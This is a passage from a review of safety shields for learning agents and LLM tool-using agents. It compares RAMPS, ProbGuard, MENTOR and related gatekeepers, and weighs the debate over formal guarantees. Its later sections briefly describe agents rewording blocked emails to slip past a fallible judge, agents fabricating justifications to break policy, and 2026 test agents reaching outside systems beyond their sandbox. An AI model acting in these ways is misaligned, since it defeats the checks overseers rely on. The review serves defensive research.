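This is better evidence than the Atari results, and it also shows a loss of reward that was mostly hidden in the Atari games. Part of that loss may be temporary, because the shielded agents were still improving on the harder course when training stopped. On the easier course, after ten times as much training, two of the three versions reached returns of 18.7 and 19.5, close to the baseline's 19.7.

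The safest agent in the table still broke the rule about once every 107 frames. The comparison changes both the shield and the type of penalty, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the shield.

### A linear model for walking robots

*Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding* (Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues, 2026) presents RAMPS, a shield for robots with too many state variables to divide the state space into a grid of cells. RAMPS learns one linear model rather than a finite abstraction. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a constant. The weights apply either to the raw measurements or to features that a neural network computes from them.

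The safety rule must consist of linear limits, such as a maximum speed. A standard solver searches for the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps up to five predicted steps within the limits. If it finds none, a backup policy takes over. The whole check takes between 0.23 and 0.40 milliseconds on average, depending on the robot.

A shield has to look several steps ahead because some actions have delayed effects. For example, a motor changes a pendulum's speed at once but its angle only one step later, so a shield that checks only the next angle can't find an action that helps.

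At each predicted step, the shield also adds a margin for the model error that could have accumulated by then. For the cart on the track, if the error is up to 0.05 per step, the margin would grow from 0.05 at the first step to 0.25 at the fifth. When Ambadkar and colleagues removed this margin, violations continued throughout training, regardless of the other settings.

The table compares total violations during training for RAMPS, three algorithms that learn to limit a cost, and SPICE, an older shield based on a learned model. PPO and SAC are the learning algorithms used with RAMPS, and "features" means the linear model works on the network's output.

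| Task | Best cost-limiting algorithm | SPICE, features | RAMPS, raw state, PPO | RAMPS, features, PPO | RAMPS, features, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 91 | 87 | 69 | 53 | 25 |
| Hopper | 620 | 459 | 193 | 172 | 49 |
| Cheetah | 122 | 169 | 7 | 26 | 21 |
| Ant | 1,221 | Failed | 162 | 111 | 242 |
| Humanoid | 172 | Failed | 137 | 154 | 11 |

The best version of RAMPS for each task had 71% to 94% fewer violations than the best rival, but an engineer has to choose a version before seeing the results. The version with features and PPO had 10% to 91% fewer violations than the best rival. Its smallest improvement was on the humanoid, where RAMPS did very well only with SAC. At least two of the three cost-limiting algorithms build on PPO, and the table has no unshielded SAC agent, so some of the shield's apparent benefit may come from SAC.

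In a harder humanoid test with limits on 21 speeds at once, RAMPS had 256 violations, while the cost-limiting algorithms had more than 3,000. RAMPS also earned about ten times as much reward as those algorithms.

The cheetah results illustrate over-blocking. The agent shielded with a model of the raw state had the fewest violations, but it earned less reward than the agent whose shield used a model with features. The raw-state model predicts less accurately, so its margins are wider and the shield changes the agent's actions more.

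### A shield that starts with a backup controller

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) assumes more prior knowledge. The builder supplies a simple backup controller and a region in which this controller can keep the system safe forever. The shield learns the dynamics by Gaussian process regression. It allows an action only if the backup controller could then very probably return the system to that region within a fixed number of steps and without a safety violation.

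The shield calculates this probability from formulas for the mean and spread of the predicted states, so it needs no rollouts. Sampling would be very slow for small risks. To certify a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step with 99% confidence, a shield would need about 46,000 safe rollouts for every decision. The paper gives this number for a risk of 1 in 100,000, but its formula requires about 460,000 rollouts at that risk.

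In all ten test environments, the shielded agents had a measured safety probability of 100% at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Violations occurred early in training, before the model's uncertainty estimates were reliable. Two algorithms that train under a safety constraint, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, often earned more reward but were less safe. In a task where a cart must balance a pole while moving at a set speed, PPO-Lagrangian earned 171 points and kept 81% of episodes safe, while the shielded agent earned 31 points.

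The result for Hopper, a one-legged robot, provides almost no evidence about the learned parts. The shield replaced all of the agent's actions with the backup controller's. The robot received the full 1,000 points for not falling over, although its task was to hop forward. Goodall and Belardinelli had also derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics. They conclude that performance depends critically on the backup controller and the size of its safe region.

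Some of the baselines look weak here too. In a driving task with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian broke the limit in every episode and still earned slightly fewer points than the shielded agent (22.9 versus 23.0). Since an agent could obey the limit and score about as well, the algorithm's settings are a more likely cause of the violations than the difficulty of the task.

### What each method knew in advance

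The table below lists these results alongside the experiments with finite models. Unless otherwise noted, the baseline is the same agent without a shield.

| Work | Tests | Known in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Grids, cliff driving | Safety labels | 8% to 45% fewer violations in training |
| Bounded prescience shielding, as tested by He and colleagues | Grids, cliff driving | Simulator | No violations on grids; 49% to 73% fewer in cliff training |
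| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023 | Five Atari games | Safety labels | 21% to 97% fewer violations in training |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024 | Safety Gym | Safety labels | 41% to 63% fewer violations in training than with an adjustable penalty |
| Ambadkar and colleagues | Pendulum, walking robots | Linear safety limits | 71% to 94% fewer violations in training than the best rival, using the best version per task |
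| Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026 | Ten control tasks | Safe set, backup controller and its safe region, noise levels | No measured violations at the end of training |
| Tappler and colleagues | Gridworlds | Safety-relevant observations | Fewer falls in large worlds of two layouts, little change in the third |
| Waga and colleagues | Seven benchmarks | Observable moves of the environment | 77% fewer bad training episodes in car racing, 20% fewer in a small grid |
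| Reed and Lahijanian | Planar system, satellite | Safe set, limits on noise and complexity | All 1,000 shielded satellites survived ten orbits; no unshielded one did |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Four offline tasks | Transition graph, unsafe and target states | More reward with small datasets; no direct count of violations |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2026 | Five small environments | Transition graph | Unsafe episodes after training fell from 99.2% to 3.9% in "gravity" |
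| Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues | Three environments, two versions each | Transition graph or minimum probability; simulator for sampling | Interval shields met the limit; point estimates often did not |
| Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall | Six environments | True probabilities | Total risk stayed within the limit everywhere |

The tests differ too much for this table to rank the methods, but the strongest results come with the most prior knowledge. For example, Goodall and Belardinelli gave a rival method, dynamic model predictive shielding (DMPS), the exact equations of motion and removed all noise, and it was perfectly safe in all ten of their environments, including Hopper. Ambadkar and colleagues report that on the walking robots of Safety-Gymnasium, DMPS and three other methods failed to train stably and had more than 1,000 violations within the first 20,000 to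 30,000 steps. The tasks were not identical, so prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

### Judging a benchmark claim

The most informative baseline is the same agent with the shield switched off and everything else unchanged, including penalties and the number of training steps. Another useful baseline is the backup policy on its own. A car that always brakes has no collisions, so avoiding collisions is impressive only if the agent also completes its task. In Hopper, the backup policy alone would have scored the same as the complete system.

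The number of training runs limits what a result can show about the method. Brorholt and colleagues could train 100 agents per setting because their environments were small, but tests with world models typically use five runs or even one. If all five agents are safe, the share of training runs that produce an unsafe agent could still be as high as 52% (Clopper–Pearson, 95% confidence).

Test episodes measure how safe one trained agent is. The agent must complete 183 episodes without a violation before the upper bound on its risk per episode drops to 2%. Running more episodes with the same agent doesn't show how another training run would turn out.

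A percentage reduction can also hide a high remaining risk. The shield in Enduro prevented about 36,000 crashes, but 132,000 remained. That many crashes may be acceptable in a game or a simulator, but not on a road.

Several of these papers also prove a guarantee, and a reader should check whether it covers the experiment. For RAMPS, the proof allows each step's prediction error to exceed the assumed bound with probability δ, so it guarantees safety over K steps with a probability of at least 1 − Kδ. If the bound is the 99th percentile of N measured errors, then

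δ = 0.01 + 1/(2N)^(1/3) + a much smaller term.

The evidence for RAMPS comes from its test results rather than its theorem. With 10,000 measured errors, δ is about 0.047, and the guarantee falls to zero within 22 steps. Even with unlimited data, it would last fewer than 100 steps, while a Hopper episode in the test by Goodall and Belardinelli lasts 1,000. The proof also requires the solver to find a safe plan at every step, but the solver did so only a little more than 98% of the time, which allows up to 20 failures in 1,000 steps.

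The Atari shield has a similar gap. With 512 rollouts and a margin of 9 percentage points, the theorem allows up to about a 13% chance that each check overestimates safety by more than the margin. This figure also assumes that the world model is accurate in every state, which is hard to verify for a model that works from screen images. Goodall and Belardinelli leave testing the theory to future work, even for models small enough to store as a table.

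## Shields as gatekeepers for general-purpose AI agents

The agents in these benchmarks steer a robot, a vehicle or a game character and choose from a fixed set of actions. A general-purpose agent is usually a large language model (LLM) that acts by calling tools, which are programs that send emails, move money, edit files or search the web. A gatekeeper for such an agent has to approve each tool call before it takes effect.

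### What the parts of a shield become

Suppose the company that owns the delivery robot also runs an LLM assistant that answers customers' emails and pays invoices. A shield for the assistant needs the same parts as the robot's shield.

| Part | Delivery robot | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's location | Facts about the session, such as "the customer has logged in" |
| Safety rule | Never enter Fallen | Company policy, usually in plain language |
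| Transition data | Recorded crossings | Logs of earlier sessions |
| Backup action | Go back to Start | Refuse the call, warn the agent or ask a person |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes states that record the agent's task, memory and earlier tool calls. Yes-or-no statements such as "budget exceeded" mark what matters for safety. A program can add up payments to check whether the budget has been exceeded, but it cannot reliably check whether an email contains personal data.

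Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses a similar assistant to distinguish these cases. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers, or a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access, by checking the log. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients requires a judge, such as another language model, and the judge makes mistakes. Ray proves that a gate with correct information about all the relevant facts can enforce any safety requirement whose violations it can recognise from the history, without ever blocking a compliant run. With a fallible judge, the gate must accept more needless blocks to miss fewer violations. Even a low miss rate adds up if the agent rewords each blocked email and tries again, just as the small risk of each ledge crossing does.

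Transition data are also harder to collect because the result of a tool call depends on customers, websites and other companies' software, all of which can change without notice. A builder can do without probabilities by treating every possible result of a call as an opponent's move, as in the water tank game, but the list of possible results still has to be complete.

Refusing an action is a safe backup for rules about what the agent does, but not always for rules about the state of the world. Ray's theory treats refusal as a safe default because a refused payment changes nothing outside the agent. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household agent that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to collect a parcel. Stopping the agent on the porch leaves the stove on. A safe backup would send the agent back or switch the stove off remotely, and the monitor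 has to react while there is still time.

### A Markov chain learned from an agent's runs

ProbGuard, which first appeared in 2025 under the name Pro2Guard, is the closest existing counterpart to a learned shield for LLM agents. It works as follows:

1. An expert defines the unsafe states and chooses a few predicates, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is one state.
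2. The agent performs the task repeatedly, and a program counts how often each state follows each other state. The result is a Markov chain, which is like an MDP without actions.
3. During a new run, the monitor looks up the current state and computes the probability that the run will stay safe.
4. If this probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning contains the rule, the current state and the predicted risk.

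For the household agent, the program adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has three possible successors and one of them never followed in 20 visits, its estimated probability is 1/23, or 4.3%. A rare accident can therefore remain in the model even if it never appears in the log. This protection may be incomplete, however, because the published algorithm includes only states that occur in the recorded runs, while the accompanying text defines the states as all combinations of predicates. If the model is built as the algorithm specifies, it would still omit a harmful state that never occurred in those runs.

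Because the chain has no actions, it describes the agent and its environment together. It predicts what this agent usually does next, much like the rollouts in latent shielding, but it cannot show which other action would be safer. If the operator switches LLMs, the old counts may no longer apply. Warnings cause a similar problem because they change the agent's behaviour, and the counts come from runs without them. Ray proves that, in general, such runs are not always enough to determine how safe or useful an agent will be once a gate starts to intervene.

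Wang and colleagues tested the household agent in a simulator. It ran on GPT-4o mini, and each chain came from 30 runs.

| Intervention | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting at the strictest threshold prevented most of the harm but also reduced completed tasks by more than four fifths. Warnings preserved 80% of the completions and still cut unsafe runs by about two thirds. However, ProbGuard never overrides the agent's choice when it only issues warnings, so in this mode it is not a shield in the strict sense.

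The other tests used a driving simulator and a control system made of neural networks and handwritten code, without an LLM. They measured how early the monitor warned of a collision or traffic violation, not whether the warning prevented it. At θ = 0.3, there were no false alarms on safe runs, and the average warning came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, depending on the scenario. A warning of 0.01 seconds is useless because each check takes about 0.1 seconds. Raising θ to 0.7 produced warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but the false-alarm rate reached 100%, at which point an alarm no longer distinguishes unsafe runs from safe ones.

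ProbGuard's PAC guarantee bounds the difference between the predicted and true probabilities of staying safe. To keep the error within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the driving models would need 185 to 1,016 runs, and the household models, which have to meet a stronger version of the guarantee, would need 530 to about 100,000. Wang and colleagues used 30 runs, so the guarantee does not apply, as they acknowledge. Even the share of safe outcomes in 30 independent runs could be off by 25 percentage points, according to Hoeffding's inequality.

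The guarantee also assumes that the future depends only on the current predicates. This assumption is wrong if the expert left out something that affects the risk, such as whether there is water in the pot.

### Rules written by people

*AgentSpec* (2025), by three of the four researchers behind ProbGuard, uses simpler, hand-written rules. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For the office assistant, the trigger could be a payment, the condition an amount above £500, and the response a request for a person's approval. Such a rule needs no transition data and works from the first run. But it covers only the situations its writer thought of, and it gives no estimate of how likely a harmless-looking step is to lead to harm later.

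Wang and colleagues consider having to write AgentSpec's rules by hand a disadvantage. Their own method still needed about 200 lines of code to define the household predicates and 250 for driving, so an expert has to decide what matters for safety with either method.

Several systems extend handwritten rules from single calls to whole sequences. *VIGIL* (2026) uses a constraint solver to check each call against the history of the run. In *Sapien* (2026), the designer describes the permitted sequences of calls, and an LLM judges conditions that only natural language can express. *CaMeLoT* (2026) checks the agent's entire plan before any of it runs. These systems work from written rules rather than learned probabilities.

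*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), another system of this kind, is closer to a classical shield. It starts from a manual written for human employees. In its example, an employee booking a business trip must check the distance first, may not fly on trips under 500 km, and may book business class only for an urgent reason and if there is no economy seat. Unshielded agents often made up an urgent reason or never booked anything.

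In MENTOR, an LLM translates the manual into temporal logic, and a program turns the formulas into a game between the agent and its tools. Solving the game shows which calls are unsafe in each state and which bring the task closer to completion. A constraint solver checks the details of each call, such as the booking class. If MENTOR blocks a call, it quotes the rule and suggests a permitted next step. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a required step is missing, until a limit on the number of calls is reached.

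MENTOR needs no transition data because the game covers every tool result that the rules distinguish, but it does depend on LLMs in two places. One LLM translates the manual, and if it makes a mistake, the shield enforces the wrong rule. Another converts the user's request and the tools' replies into facts for the game, and an error in those facts makes the shield look up the wrong state. Anand and colleagues test the translated rules on example runs labelled by a further LLM, but they point out that agreement on these examples does not prove the translation correct.

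The metric is how often an agent completed a task and followed the manual in all five attempts. The table shows some results for the version of MENTOR that sends its advice as text.

| Domain | Agent | No shield | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | Gemma 4 | 51% | 62% | 72% |
| Retail | Gemma 4 | 16% | 19% | 40% |
| Retail | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23% | – | 26% |
| Airline | GPT-5.4 mini | 34% | – | 61% |
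| Bank | Llama 3.1 | 0% | – | 76% |
| Bank | Qwen3.6 | 82% | – | 90% |

Most of these gains are large, but the small one for Claude Haiku 4.5 could be due to chance, since each domain has only 39 to 57 tasks. AgentSpec's rules came from MENTOR's translation procedure, so the comparison mainly tests how the two systems enforce rules. Anand and colleagues found that agents under the other guards often kept repeating a blocked call because they got no advice on what to do instead. A good backup action for an LLM agent therefore seems to include advice.

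These figures do not measure how often a shielded agent broke a rule, because a run can also fail when the agent never finishes. MENTOR checks only tool calls, so it cannot stop the agent from giving a customer false information in a message.

### From 2,000 states to a billion

ProbGuard's timing tests went up to 32 states, the number that five predicates produce. The five environments in which Brorholt and colleagues tested their learned shields in August 2026 had between 202 and 2,000 states, so 11 predicates would be enough to describe the largest. Thirty predicates are not many for an assistant that handles email, files and payments, but they produce 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, combinations.

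Computing and storing a shield of this size would be feasible. The best synthesis methods can already handle this many states, and storing one bit per state takes up 134 megabytes per action. Collecting the data is harder. Visiting every state once, at one visit per second, would take 34 years, and a single visit provides almost no information about rare accidents. Many combinations never occur in practice, which reduces the number of states to visit, but the builder still needs data on unusual combinations because those may be the dangerous ones.

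Splitting the model into parts can help. If 30 predicates fall into three groups of ten that do not affect each other, three models with 1,024 states each can replace one with about a billion. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) develops this idea for agents that cannot fully observe their state. The shield has to track the set of states the agent might be in, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the number of states.

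Carr and colleagues divide a model into parts, such as the regions of a map, and compute a shield for each. Each part also includes the states just across its border, so its shield can block a move into an unsafe state on the other side. At runtime, the agent may take only actions that all the shields allow. Carr and colleagues prove that the combined shield keeps the agent out of every unsafe state if the parts together cover the whole model and the model contains every possible transition.

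| Task | States in the full model | Time for one shield | States in the parts | Time for the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze with traps | 257 | 1 h 45 min | 101 | 25 min |
| Larger maze | 401 | Time limit exceeded | 145 | 27 min |
| Rover that has to refuel | 4,609 | Time limit exceeded | 1,235 | 14 min |
| Intercepting a robot | 9,690 | 31 min | 4,705 | 8 min |
| Intercepting a robot, larger grid | 49,235 | Time limit exceeded | 10,032 | 1 h 17 min |

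Carr and colleagues say their method keeps agents safe in environments two orders of magnitude larger than other model-based methods can handle. Their list of computing times shows a smaller gain. The largest model for which they computed a single shield has 10,368 states, and the largest full model listed has 49,235, about five times as many.

The method also depends on how well the problem divides into separate parts. Regions of a map interact only at their borders, but an office assistant can read a confidential file with one tool and send its contents with another. A shield for the email tool can prevent the leak only if its model records where the text came from. If ten of the 30 predicates matter in every part and the other 20 form two groups of ten, each part has 2²⁰ states, and the two parts have about 2.1 million in total. This is far fewer than a billion, but about a thousand times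 the size of the largest environment that Brorholt and colleagues used.

### The case for gatekeepers

The argument for building gatekeepers anyway rests on a comparison with other safety-critical technology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) notes that critical infrastructure has to meet high safety standards. It argues that some AI systems may soon be at least as critical and should therefore meet standards at least as strict. Above a certain level of risk or capability, developers would have to show with high confidence that a system is safe. The paper argues that research could plausibly make such guarantees feasible without making the systems uncompetitive.

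ARIA, a British public funder of research, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It aimed to show that advanced AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes an early call for organisations that wanted to use such a gatekeeper in energy networks, clinical trials or telecommunications.

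The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that it had cancelled the part that would have trained specialised AI systems because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary skills. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that the £18 million for that part went to tools for mathematical modelling and proof instead. She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

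The programme is still accepting proposals until the end of October 2026, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann's plan still includes shield-like systems, in which a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller together meet a certified safety requirement. Her doubt about gatekeepers for AI in general is about political agreement, and she has not found that the technology fails.

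### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that no one has the models that formal safety guarantees require. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of formal rules, and that even with complete rules, nobody could measure the current state of the world accurately enough to prove much about an AI system acting in it.

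In the comments on Dickson's essay, a supporter of formal verification replied that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design systems whose safety is provable. The same commenter expected AI to match human PhDs at proving theorems by 2026. Another commenter, who is enthusiastic about software that carries its own proofs, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

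The reply is partly convincing for software. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. AI could greatly reduce the work such proofs require. But a program is something people built and can inspect completely. A better theorem prover doesn't supply missing facts about how a microbe behaves or how a customer will react to an email.

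In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the models some proposals call for would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks verified tools could not compete with generally capable AI. Dalrymple and colleagues are more optimistic that they could compete, but neither side has tested its view on a general-purpose system.

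Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits are theoretical as well as practical. One argument is that even simplified forms of the problem a system faces in verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no method is likely to solve every case efficiently. This objection is weaker against a particular gatekeeper, which has to solve only the cases it encounters. Constraint solvers such as the one in MENTOR often quickly solve problems that are intractable in the worst case.

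The strongest answer to Dickson is that a shield does not need a complete model of the world. The water tank's model left out the heater, and MENTOR enforces a travel policy without a model of how airlines set their prices. But in both cases, the designers knew which harm they wanted to prevent and could work out what affects it. If the rule is "do not cause serious harm by any means", nobody can list in advance which details are safe to leave out.

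### Gatekeepers for one domain and for every domain

Experiments suggest that narrow gatekeepers, which cover one tool or one kind of task, can work. MENTOR improved compliance in office and customer-service tasks with a written manual, and ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour in simulated households. The evidence is stronger for rules about recorded facts, such as which call came first, than for predicted risks. Only ProbGuard learns its model from data, and its tests used too few runs to support its guarantee. Neither study shows what happens when an agent looks for ways around the gatekeeper.

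A general gatekeeper would have to recognise any serious harm that an agent might cause with any tool. None of the systems described here is designed to do this, so support for the idea comes from arguments and from results in narrow domains. Combining many narrow gatekeepers does not produce a general one if tool calls that are harmless separately can cause harm together, as in the example of the confidential file.

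An agent may also act through a channel that the model leaves out. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems that were not meant to be part of the test. A shield whose model assumes an isolated test environment has no state to represent the resulting harm. Checking the model more thoroughly would not reveal this omission, just as it would not reveal transitions missing from a robot's log.

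Designers can reduce this risk by refusing every call to a tool that has no model. This works only if the gatekeeper controls every way the agent can affect the outside world, and if the permitted tools cannot do more than their models describe. A tool that runs arbitrary code fails the second condition, because the code can do almost anything the computer allows. Without such tools, the agent is easier to shield but can do much less of the work people want from a general-purpose agent.
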